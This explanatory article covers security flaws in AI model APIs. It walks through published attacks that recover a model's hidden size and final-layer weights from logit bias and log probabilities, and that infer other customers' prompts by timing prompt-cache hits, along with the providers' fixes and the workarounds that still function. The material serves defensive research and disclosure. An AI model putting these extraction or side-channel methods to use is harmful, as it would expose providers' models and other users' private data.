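# Security flaws in AI model APIs that expose unreleased models, weights and data

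## What a model API does and what it can give away

An application programming interface, or API, is a set of commands through which one program asks another to do something. Companies that train large language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to them through APIs. A customer's program sends text over the internet, and the company runs the model on machines it controls and sends back an answer. The customer pays for each use and never receives the model itself.

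The business depends on that last point. The machines that answer customers' questions also hold the model, other customers' text and sometimes models that the company has not announced, but customers should receive only the answer. Between 2024 and 2026, people also obtained a small part of a commercial model's weights, reasoning that providers had hidden, other customers' data, and the use of models that were not publicly available. Understanding how they did so requires some idea of what happens between a question and its answer.

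### From request to answer

Suppose an insurance company's program asks a model to summarise a claim letter. The request contains the model's name, a prompt (the letter and instructions to summarise it) and an API key, a secret string that identifies the insurer and determines what it is allowed to do.

The provider's software first looks up the key in its account records, which hold each customer's identity, billing details and permissions. If this check let everyone through, strangers could run models for free and perhaps read the account records too. Even when the check works, it can admit the wrong person, because it can't distinguish the key's owner from anyone else who has the key. If a developer at the insurer leaves the key in a public code repository, anyone who finds it there can use the company's account.

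Next, the software routes the request by matching the model name in it to a group of machines that run that model. Its list of names may well be longer than the public catalogue, because staff and selected partners also need access to test versions. The provider therefore has to check both that the key is genuine and that its owner may use this particular model. Without the second check, anyone with a genuine key who learns or guesses the name of an unreleased model can query it. Many cloud platforms also host models that belong to their customers, called tenants, on shared infrastructure. A routing fault there can send one tenant's text to another.

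A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a block of intermediate numbers for each token of the prompt. The insurer's program probably puts the same two pages of instructions in front of every claim letter, so recomputing their numbers each time would be wasteful. Providers therefore keep the numbers in a prompt cache and reuse them when a later prompt starts the same way. OpenAI may store them in encrypted form on the machines that hold its graphics processors, and keeps them for no more than 24 hours. An intruder who could read and decrypt a cache might reconstruct customers' text from it. A prompt whose beginning is already cached also gets a faster reply, so if customers share a cache, one of them can time replies to learn that somebody else recently sent the same text.

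The prompt then reaches the inference server, the software that loads a model's weights and uses them to answer requests. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and a large model has many billions of them. The server must hold them in memory in a form it can compute with, alongside the prompts of the customers it is serving. This makes it the worst place on the route for a break-in. A single flaw that lets an outsider run their own program on the server (remote code execution) can expose the weights, the prompts and the passwords the server uses for other systems.

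To produce an answer, the model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The server turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, so the model computes about 100,000 scores for each token in the answer. The customer normally sees none of them. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, called log probabilities, because developers use them to judge how sure a model is. These numbers are computed from the model's weights and contain some information about them.

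Newer models also write a reasoning trace, a long working-out of the problem, before they answer. Most providers hide or summarise it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the large providers do not want to store traces between turns of a conversation, so they send the trace to the customer's program as a block of encrypted text, which the program returns with its next request. The encryption has to keep the customer from reading the trace and let the provider detect any change to it. Customers therefore keep on their own disks, and sometimes publish, traces that they cannot read.

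The provider keeps copies after the insurer has received its summary. OpenAI stores abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, or longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. Uploaded files remain until the customer deletes them or until an expiry date the customer sets. Approved customers can get what OpenAI calls Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse logs but does not cover every part of the API. File storage is one exception, so an insurer with Zero Data Retention that uploads a folder of claims still leaves a copy with OpenAI. An intruder would find recent fragments in the cache, but could read weeks of text from a great many customers in the logs.

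Many requests also pass through a reseller or a tool maker, whose systems receive both the key and the prompt. A model may also call outside services while it works, and OpenAI warns its customers that data sent to those services is subject to the services' own retention rules.

### What there is to lose

"Stealing a model" can mean several things, and what a provider can do afterwards depends largely on which one happened.

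Using a model without permission is the less serious loss. Someone with a stolen key or a way into an unreleased model can send prompts and read answers only while the provider's servers respond, and any filters and rate limits on the service still apply. The provider can revoke the key or close the route, and may be able to see in its logs what the intruder asked.

Someone who has copied a model's weights can run it without the provider's machines if they have suitable hardware and know the model's design. They can then use it without anyone logging their questions, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and pass copies on. A provider can end unauthorized access through an API within minutes by revoking the key, but it has no comparable way to stop the use of copied weights.

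Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, makes this distinction somewhat less clear. An intruder or a paying customer who collects enough answers can train a different model to imitate the original. The imitation has some of the original's abilities but none of its weights, and it keeps working after the provider closes the account. Unauthorised use is therefore only partly reversible, because the provider can block further answers but cannot retrieve those already given.

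Architecture details are facts about a model's design, such as how many layers it has and their width, which is how many numbers the model carries from one layer to the next. Companies guard these details. OpenAI withheld even the model's size from its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo without extracting any of its weights. Wider models tend to be larger overall, so the width gives a competitor a clue to the model's size, but it isn't enough to run the model. Once such a detail leaks, the provider cannot make it secret again and can only wait for the model to go out of date.

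When an API exposes an unreleased model, the provider loses control over how the model is used and when it is revealed. Outsiders may learn that it exists and what it can do, and they may use it before the company has finished safety testing or added the filters planned for the public version. The provider can stop further use by closing off access, but outsiders will still know what they have learned about the model.

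Reasoning traces can expose both the provider's methods and the customer's data. Panfilov and colleagues describe them as far more detailed than the visible answer, which makes them valuable for distillation. They can also contain whatever the customer supplied, including personal details and passwords, and sometimes information that the model drew from stored memory rather than the user's input. A provider that stops accepting old encrypted reasoning blocks can protect those that nobody has decoded yet, but not those already decoded.

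Finally, a model API can expose customers' prompts and files. If a leaked prompt contains an API key, the customer can replace the key, but a diagnosis leaked in a claim letter can't be made private again. The patient usually has no account with the provider and doesn't know the letter was sent there.

### Seven kinds of flaw

The flaws that expose these assets differ in what fails:

- Outputs can carry too much information, so that a customer who asks permitted questions can work out facts about the model from the numbers in the replies.
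- Side channels give information away through by-products such as the timing or size of a reply, even when its content is harmless.
- Encrypted data may lack a tie to its owner, in which case the provider's systems will accept and decrypt it for whoever presents it, as Panfilov and colleagues found with reasoning blocks.
- Access checks can be missing or too generous, and then a valid key (or no key at all) opens a model or a record to which its holder has no right.
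- Separation between tenants can break, as it did in September 2025 when, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), the company's Vertex AI platform delivered a limited number of responses to the wrong recipients.
- Serving software contains bugs like any other software, and the gravest of them let an outsider run programs on the machine that holds the weights.
- Third parties such as resellers, contractors and tool makers can lose the keys and prompts in their care while every system at the provider works as it should.

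Informative outputs, fast replies to cached prompts and encrypted blocks that work anywhere are deliberate features, built for convenience or speed, so a tester who compares the software with its specification will find nothing wrong. Broken access checks and software bugs are mistakes, and the usual methods of security testing are better suited to them.

### How flaws become public, or do not

Security researchers and companies have an established convention for handling such flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately and publishes only after the company has had time to fix it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) is typical. Reporters must go no further into a system than they need to show that the flaw exists, must not keep any data they come across, and must wait for written notice before telling anyone else. Anthropic promises to acknowledge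 a report within three business days and not to sue people who follow the rules. The policy does not cover systems run by contractors or other outside firms, even under an Anthropic web address, so a researcher who finds a flaw in one of them has to contact its operator.

In a bug bounty, a company pays for reports that meet its terms, which also steer researchers towards some flaws and away from others. Anthropic's public bounty of May 2026 accepts flaws in infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Extracting hidden reasoning can involve both a jailbreak and an underlying design error in the API. In March of that year, OpenAI (2026) partly addressed this problem by opening a second bounty that accepts model outputs containing proprietary information about reasoning. Reports of access beyond a user's permissions still go to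 its older security bounty.

A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists many repaired flaws, each under a number such as CVE-2025-11915. Approved organisations assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), and the approved organisation for a product is often its maker. The system works well for software that customers install, because they can look up a number, see which versions have the flaw, and update their own copy if it is affected.

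Users of a model API can't take any of those steps. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that usually only the provider of a cloud service knows which version is running. Cloud companies long saw no need to announce a repair unless customers had to act. Lisa Olson of Microsoft's security response team described that practice in Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) and announced that Microsoft would drop it for critical flaws. Google Cloud made the same commitment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. It has since gone a little further by assigning a CVE number to the flaw that misdirected Vertex AI responses, although it rated the flaw only medium and customers didn't have to act.

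In its November 2025 policy, by contrast, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "will generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". It also excludes misconfigurations, and the policy covers only flaws found outside the company's standard internal security processes. A model API is almost entirely server-side, so most flaws in OpenAI's own API will get no CVE ID from OpenAI, however serious they are.

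The catalogue's rules allow some discretion here, though perhaps not quite as much as OpenAI takes. The CVE Program recommends, but does not require, a number for any flaw that could cause significant harm. It forbids numbering organisations from deciding whether to assign one based solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or artificial intelligence. If a flaw is already public and the responsible company declines to number it, a supervising body in the programme must judge the case and, if it finds a vulnerability, direct another organisation to assign the number. But this procedure covers only public flaws. If a provider finds and quietly fixes a flaw, or a reporter never writes it up, there may be nothing to judge, so the lack of a CVE entry is poor evidence that an API has been secure.

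The rules advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available, which would seem to exclude a flaw in a company's internal test tools. It is harder to exclude a faulty check in the public API that gives customers access to an unreleased model, because the API itself is on public sale.

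## Recovering part of a model's weights from its outputs (2024)

In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues published a way to work out one layer of a commercial model's weights by sending ordinary requests to its public API. The method needed two documented settings of OpenAI's and Google's APIs and fairly elementary linear algebra. Most of the group worked at Google DeepMind, and one member worked at OpenAI. The group recalls having the idea in 2020 but seeing no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs behind products such as ChatGPT.

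Both companies changed their APIs before the paper came out. The changes blocked the original, cheap attack, but a slower version still worked.

### Why the scores reveal the model's width

Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, g. The length of that list is the model's hidden size, or width. The final layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in g. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in that token's row by the matching number in g and adds up the results. These scores are called logits, and the full list of them is z = Wg.

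W has many more rows than columns. The LLaMA models, whose designs are public, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192. The smallest of them therefore computes 32,000 logits for each token it generates from only 4,096 numbers. This makes most of the logits redundant, and an attacker can use that redundancy to work out the hidden size.

For example, suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two, and three prompts produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1).

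| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| claim | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| no | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| yes | (−1, 3) | 1 | 8 | −6 |

The logit of "no" for the third prompt, for instance, is 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7.

A customer who can see the three columns of logits, but not W or the hidden vectors, can still find the hidden size. In every row, the third column equals twice the first minus the second. For "yes", that is 2 × 1 − 8 = −6. Any further prompt would also give a column that mixes the first two, because every hidden vector in this model is a mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 3). The rank of a table is the smallest number of its columns from which you can build all the rest. Here the rank stays at two, which is the hidden size, however many more prompts the customer tries.

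Nobody can spot such mixtures by eye among thousands of columns, so the customer computes the table's singular values. These measure how far the columns spread in each of a series of perpendicular directions, from widest to narrowest. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank. For the toy table, the singular values are about 11.9, 8.5 and 0.

Real servers round their numbers, so singular values that should be zero come out tiny instead. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for a sharp drop, where one singular value is many times larger than the next. They first tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048. They found no drop with fewer than 2,048 prompts, and adding prompts beyond 2,048 did not increase the number of large singular values.

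The method found the hidden size to within one dimension on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it estimated 757, but the actual size is 768. Carlini and colleagues examined the model's hidden vectors and found that, at its default numerical precision, they varied in only 757 directions. The method therefore measures the number of dimensions a model uses, which is usually, but not necessarily, the hidden size its designers chose.

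### Why the weights come out scrambled

The same table of logits also contains a transformed version of W. The toy customer could use the first two columns of logits as the final layer, so that the row for "yes" is (1, 8) and the row for "no" is (3, −1). With the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) for the three prompts, this layer gives exactly the same logits as the true one. Any other prompt also has a hidden vector that makes the logits match.

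Customers cannot find out which version is right by sending more prompts. If W is multiplied by any square table G that has an inverse (a second table that undoes it), and every hidden vector is multiplied by that inverse, the two changes cancel out and the logits stay the same. Customers who see only logits can therefore recover no more than W multiplied by some unknown G. G has four numbers in the toy example and about 16.8 million in a model of width 4,096.

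In most modern models, fewer choices of G are possible because the model rescales the hidden vector to a standard length just before the last layer, a step called normalisation. Only a G that preserves lengths, meaning a rotation or a reflection, can then leave the outputs unchanged. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for all the common model designs, nobody can remove this remaining ambiguity from the outputs alone. They had an efficient procedure only for recovering the layer up to an arbitrary G.

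### Scores that the API did not return

OpenAI's API returned log probabilities rather than logits, and only for the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a setting called logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the server adds to the logit of a chosen token before it computes probabilities. Developers use it to ban a word or restrict the model to a short list of answers. A single request could bias up to 300 tokens.

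A token's log probability is its logit minus a correction that is the same for every token in one reply. Subtracting the log probabilities of two tokens in the same reply removes the correction and leaves the difference between their logits. To learn the logit of an obscure token, a customer therefore only has to add a bias large enough to move that token into the top five.

Suppose the toy model's API returns the two best tokens. For the second prompt these are "yes", with a logit of 8, and "maybe", with 4. The token "no", at −1, would normally never appear. If the customer adds a bias of 10 to "no", its score rises to 9, and the reply lists "no" with a log probability of −0.32 and "yes" with −1.32. Write r for the reference token ("yes"), i for the token of interest ("no"), y for the log probabilities in the reply and B for the bias. Then

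zᵣ − zᵢ = yᵣ − yᵢ + B = −1.32 + 0.32 + 10 = 9,

which is indeed the gap between 8 and −1. (Carlini and colleagues print this line with the sign of B reversed, but their own definitions give the version here.)

Each reply contains five log probabilities, one used as the reference and four new ones, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 requests for each prompt. The customer learns the logits only relative to one another, but that is enough, because subtracting each column's average removes the unknown constant in that column and can't raise the rank above the hidden size. Someone who wants only the hidden size can skip most of the vocabulary, because any set of tokens somewhat larger than the hidden size will show the same drop in the singular values.

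A tighter limit on these settings would not necessarily have stopped the attack. Carlini and colleagues considered a hypothetical API that returns the log probability of the most likely token and allows only a bias of −1 or 0. Applying the −1 bias to an unlikely token makes the most likely token very slightly more probable, and an attacker can calculate the unlikely token's probability from the size of that increase. This still recovers the logits, but with about 6 bits of precision instead of 23.

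### What the attack recovered

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models. They found the hidden size of each, and OpenAI confirmed that every figure was exactly right.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Queries to find it | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
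| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

One sentence in the paper says the layer attack worked on all five models, but the results table marks it as not carried out on the last three, "to preserve security of the weights". The group extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, two small models that were already old.

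To check each extracted layer, the researchers had to find the G that best aligned it with the true weights and measure the remaining difference. A wrong layer would not align closely, even though a G for ada has a million adjustable numbers. The vocabulary is far larger than the hidden size, so each column of W imposes many more conditions than G has numbers to adjust for that column. The typical remaining error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. By comparison, the weights of a randomly initialised model were off by about 0.02 in the tests on open models.

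The logits also revealed which of two common methods some models use to normalise the hidden vector. LayerNorm removes a dimension that RMSNorm keeps, and the singular values showed that ada and babbage use LayerNorm. Carlini and colleagues could not run this test on the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted the data from those models.

At OpenAI's request, the researchers did not publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models, and they destroyed everything they had collected in the attack. They did publish the sizes of ada, babbage and babbage-002, since OpenAI had by then retired those models.

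### A second measurement, and another use for it

The hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo was hard to keep secret because another group had found the same weakness. In the same month, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the size at 4,096 and put the cost of such work at under $1,000.

Their estimate of the model's hidden size, 4,096, is uncertain. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from the model in February 2024, and the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They reasoned that the true size was probably 4,096 because faulty outputs can only raise the count and hidden sizes are traditionally powers of two. About 500 corrupted outputs would account for the gap. They may be right, but the argument from powers of two is weak, since two of the four LLaMA sizes (5,120 and 6,656) and babbage-002's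 1,536 are not powers of two. The measurement supports only an upper limit of roughly 4,650. Carlini and colleagues know the exact sizes of two other versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but cannot say whether those sizes match the estimate.

Finlayson and colleagues also guessed at the size of the whole model. Most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 have around 7 billion weights, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about that many for each token. They added that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

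Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what customers could do with the method. A model's possible logit columns fill a flat region within the much larger space of all possible columns. They call this region the model's image. Retraining the last layer shifts the image, so it works as a kind of fingerprint. They tested this on copies of Pythia 70M, a small open model, saved at different points in its training. An output from one copy fitted that copy's image but not the images of the copies saved just before and after it, or of any similar model.

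A customer who records the image can therefore distinguish between kinds of unannounced change. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the image stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained some part of the model other than the last layer. If the image changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that a small, structured change in the image might reveal LoRA, an efficient method of retraining that adds a compact correction to the weights, but they left testing this to others. An auditor could also use the image to catch a company reselling someone else's open model in breach of its licence, unless the company had retrained the model slightly to avoid detection.

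For this reason they preferred to call the leak a feature, and argued that providers had no need to change their APIs. They reasoned partly that a competitor gains little from learning a model's hidden size, which is fair, and partly that customers gain a lot from being able to audit a provider, which is more doubtful. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considered the technique as a way to catch providers who quietly swap in a cheaper model. It worked on the models tested, but such extraction methods often need a vast number of queries, so the audit would mostly suit researchers with a budget and is impractical as a routine check for typical users.

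### How the providers changed their APIs

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023 and gave them the customary 90 days. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited the combined use of log probabilities and logit bias.

OpenAI's server still applies logit bias when it picks the next token, but it now reports log probabilities as they were before the bias. A customer can still push an obscure token into the text, but doing so no longer changes the reported log probabilities. Carlini and colleagues describe Google's change only in general terms, as a limit on queries that use both logit bias and log probabilities. Anthropic needed no fix because it had never offered logit bias.

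OpenAI's customers noticed quickly. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer described giving certain tokens a bias of 100 so that the API would report log probabilities for only those tokens. For example, a program that asks a model to grade an essay from A to E might need to know how close the call was between B and C. With the old API, it could force all five letters into the list of reported tokens and compare them. With the new one, it sees a letter's probability only if the letter is among the most likely tokens without a bias. OpenAI may have softened the loss, since a user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, reported at about the same time that the API would return the top 20 tokens instead of the top five. That would be enough for most grading, though it doesn't help anyone who needs the probability of a rare word.

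Google's customers who relied on both settings in one request similarly had to choose between steering the output and measuring the model's confidence. OpenAI had already imposed a similar restriction in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log probabilities with "echo", a setting that repeats the prompt in the reply. That combination had returned log probabilities for every token of the prompt at once, which would have made the extraction even cheaper.

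Carlini and colleagues had discussed stricter fixes, each with drawbacks. Removing logit bias altogether would stop the attack, but it would also break tools that use the setting to control what a model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that control. A provider could cap the number of biased requests per prompt, but it would then have to track every customer's queries and pool them across accounts to catch someone who had opened several. It could also disguise the model's hidden size. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise. This defence doesn't restrict customers' settings, but it protects only the hidden size.

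*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that, as of late 2025, customers could use logit bias to find the log probability of any token through two of OpenAI's APIs. In 2026 OpenAI still documents logit bias, with the same range from −100 to 100. But *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's main interfaces, warns that support for settings differs between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models", so a developer can't assume that a recent model supports either logit bias or log probabilities. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user found that Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface rejected requests for log probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash. That is an older model, and the error doesn't show whether Google's own interface would reject them too.

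### What still leaks

The fix made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. Carlini and colleagues had already found a way to run it without log probabilities. The customer raises the bias on a token step by step until the model picks it, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. Adjusting many tokens at once reduced this to 3.7 queries per logit, about fifteen times the quarter of a query needed in the original attack. They estimated that the attack would cost ten times as much. If that factor held for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, extracting the last layer would have cost around $20,000 instead of $2,000, which would deter a curious student but would be unlikely to deter a rival company.

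*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), which is about recovering hidden prompts, uses the same method against the repaired OpenAI API. The customer finds the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token, then calculates that token's log probability from the bias and the log probability of the token the model would choose without it. Each extra digit of precision takes a few more queries. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that once somebody has mapped a model's image and published it, everyone else can reconstruct a full set of outputs from about as many tokens as the hidden size, instead of the whole vocabulary.

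Adding noise to the logits is another defence, though it may protect the weights better than the hidden size. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added random errors to the logits of a toy model with a hidden size of 64. Even when the errors were as large as the typical logit, the singular values still dropped at 64, revealing the hidden size, but the error in the recovered layer grew in step with the noise. This is one independent researcher's result on a very small model, but it is consistent with an experiment by Carlini and colleagues. They stored the weights of LLaMA 7B at lower precision, which acts as a kind of noise, and found the hidden size as easily as before. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes more deliberate changes to the logits, modelled on those that providers use to watermark text, to conceal the hidden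 size.

The twenty log probabilities still available can also carry other kinds of information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's top logits could predict, better than chance, attributes that the query had not asked about. The classifiers needed as few as 100 examples and only the top 20 logits. This doesn't help recover the weights. It matters mainly when the customer isn't supposed to see the whole input, for example when a company has put its own instructions before the user's question.

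### How much of the model this was

LLaMA 7B's last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model. For LLaMA 65B the share is about 0.4%, because the other layers grow much faster than the last one as models get larger. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so the share would be nearly 6% if it had a hidden size of 4,096 and 7 billion parameters, but both of those figures are guesses. The attacker doesn't recover the last layer completely, because the unknown matrix G accounts for about an eighth of the numbers in LLaMA 7B's last layer.

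The attack recovered only one layer, so nobody could use the result to run the model, as they could with a full set of weights copied from a data centre. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence. They valued the result because nobody had previously extracted precise information about a deployed transformer (the design used by nearly all language models) from its public API. Earlier attacks of this type had copied entire networks, but only small ones of a simpler design, and they required far more control over the inputs than any commercial API allows.

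An attacker could recover the last layer more exactly by narrowing down the unknown G. Because of normalisation, the logits lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), and fitting that ellipsoid would reduce G to a rotation or reflection. Finlayson and colleagues did this in 2025 for a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden size of 64. The computation needed grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so a hidden size of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as much. They consider it infeasible for commercial models and propose using the ellipsoid to verify outputs. A provider could prove that an output came from its model by showing that the logits lie on the secret ellipsoid, which an outsider can't fake without first fitting it. Carlini and colleagues mention another way to narrow down G. Providers often store weights as coarsely rounded numbers,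 and probably only one choice of G would turn the scrambled layer back into such numbers. Finding it is very hard in general, though it might be easier for particular models.

The attack works because the model's last step is a plain multiplication, with nothing after it to obscure the result. Earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, which no multiplication can reproduce, and Carlini and colleagues note that a single one of these is enough to break the method. They thought that extending the attack directly to the whole model was probably impossible, but that someone might find a different attack.

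Khilar argues that the obstacle is more basic than a missing technique, because very different layers can produce identical outputs. In one of his toy models, the inputs used only 8 of 64 dimensions, and he could alter 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one part of the next layer down without changing any logit. He could also add two neurons that cancelled each other out, so even the layer's size could not be determined from outside. The proportion of weights that can be altered this way could be very different in a real model, because customers' prompts are far more varied than the toy model's inputs. The ambiguity also matters less to a thief who only wants a model that behaves like the original, since a working copy can do without weights that never affect an answer. Such a thief can try distillation instead, and the answers it requires remain available to any paying customer despite the restrictions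 on log probabilities and logit bias.

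## Learning about other users' prompts from response times

The attack on OpenAI's last layer used numbers in the API's replies. The timing of replies can also reveal information if customers share a prompt cache, as they did at several providers in 2024.

### Why a repeated prompt gets a faster reply

A prompt cache stores a set of numbers for each token, called key-value (KV) states. In the models behind chat services, a token's KV states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the states for the first 1,000 tokens stay the same whatever comes next. A server that still has them from an earlier request can start at token 1,001 and respond sooner.

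The two prompts must match exactly from the beginning. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cached prompt that reads "The quick brown fox jumps". A prompt that begins "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse the work on the first four words, but "A quick brown fox jumps" can reuse nothing, because changing the first word alters the numbers the model computes for every word after it.

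Longer matches save more time. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) ran a small open model on a single graphics processor. A match of 1,024 tokens saved 68 milliseconds, and a match of 4,096 tokens saved about 300.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that serving software files each cache entry under a code that it computes from the text alone, so if all customers share a cache, one customer's request can match an entry that another customer created.

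An attacker can test whether someone has sent a particular document by sending its opening, asking for a one-token answer and timing the reply. An unusually fast reply suggests that the text was already in the cache.

### An audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues at Stanford University tested 17 API providers in September and early October 2024. They used their own accounts for both victim and attacker. To produce a cache hit, the victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. To produce a cache miss, they sent new random letters that nobody could plausibly have sent before. They collected 250 response times of each kind, in random order.

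Response times vary for many reasons, such as network delays and busy servers, so the researchers needed a way to tell a real difference from luck. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the cut-off time that best separates two sets of measurements. Here is an invented example with eight times of each kind:

| Prompt | Response times in milliseconds, sorted |
|---|---|
| Repeated opening | 212, 219, 224, 231, 238, 246, 305, 322 |
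| New text | 291, 298, 304, 309, 315, 321, 330, 342 |

Within 246 milliseconds, six of the eight repeated prompts had received a reply, but none of the eight new ones had. This gap is 75 percentage points, and no other cut-off gives a larger one. If the provider cached nothing, every split of the 16 times into two groups of eight would be equally likely. Of the 12,870 possible splits, 120 show a gap at least this large in the same direction, so the probability of such a gap arising by chance is about 0.9%.

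Many researchers would accept that as evidence of caching, since the usual threshold is 5%. But at 5%, testing 17 providers would produce about one false accusation on average even if none cached anything. Gu and colleagues set their threshold at one in 100 million, and lowered it further when they tried several settings or used two clocks. The example falls far short of that standard. No result from fewer than 15 response times of each kind could meet it, even if every repeated prompt was faster than every new one. With 250 of each, a gap of roughly 27 percentage points is enough.

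The researchers detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of the eight, a prompt could match cached text from a stranger's account: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this applied to an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation already stated.

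The strict threshold makes these positive findings very reliable, but a negative finding is weaker evidence. Gu and colleagues found no difference in the response times of DeepSeek's API, even though the API reported that it had used a cache. Some other providers in the negative group may also have been caching prompts.

An attacker would also have a harder job than the auditors, who could average over hundreds of requests. Single response times identified hits with a score of around 0.8 at most providers, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The fastest replies were almost certainly hits, but many hits were too slow to stand out. Accuracy fell towards the level of guessing as prompts became much shorter than 1,000 tokens.

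### What the timing revealed about an OpenAI model

The audit also revealed an unpublished detail of the design of OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small. Embedding models are mainly either encoders or decoders. In an encoder, the numbers computed for each token depend on the whole text, including later tokens, so a different ending changes all of them and leaves nothing to reuse. In a decoder, the design that chat models use, each token's numbers depend only on that token and earlier ones.

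text-embedding-3-small replied faster to prompts that had the same opening as an earlier prompt but a different ending. Gu and colleagues checked that the returned embedding changed with the ending, which ruled out OpenAI returning a stored answer for similar text. They concluded that the model, if it is a transformer, is a decoder. As with the hidden size in the previous section, a competitor would learn something about the model's design but would not obtain a model it could run.

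Separating customers' caches does not stop this kind of leak, because a single customer can send both the first request and the repeat. To hide the design, a provider would have to turn off caching or delay replies to cached prompts.

### What the providers changed

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publication. At least five providers made changes, including no longer sharing caches between organisations and updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding API before the paper came out.

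The largest providers now publish where the boundaries lie:

- OpenAI does not share caches between organisations or between processing regions.
- Google Cloud separates them by project, which is a subdivision of a customer's account.
- Microsoft does not share them between Azure subscriptions.
- Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, an early version of the company's documentation, describes caches as isolated between organisations.

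Within those boundaries, a customer can detect cache hits without timing responses. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all report in each reply how many tokens came from the cache, because they charge less for them. Two employees who share an organisation's account could therefore use this count to test guesses about each other's prompts. The same problem arises when a company serves thousands of its own users through one account. OpenAI warns about "cache-hit probing" between such users and lets developers give each user a separate cache key. Google similarly tells operators of shared proxies to match the cache boundaries to their users' permissions. Both measures depend on developers, who probably won't take them if they haven't heard of the problem.

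### What separate caches cost

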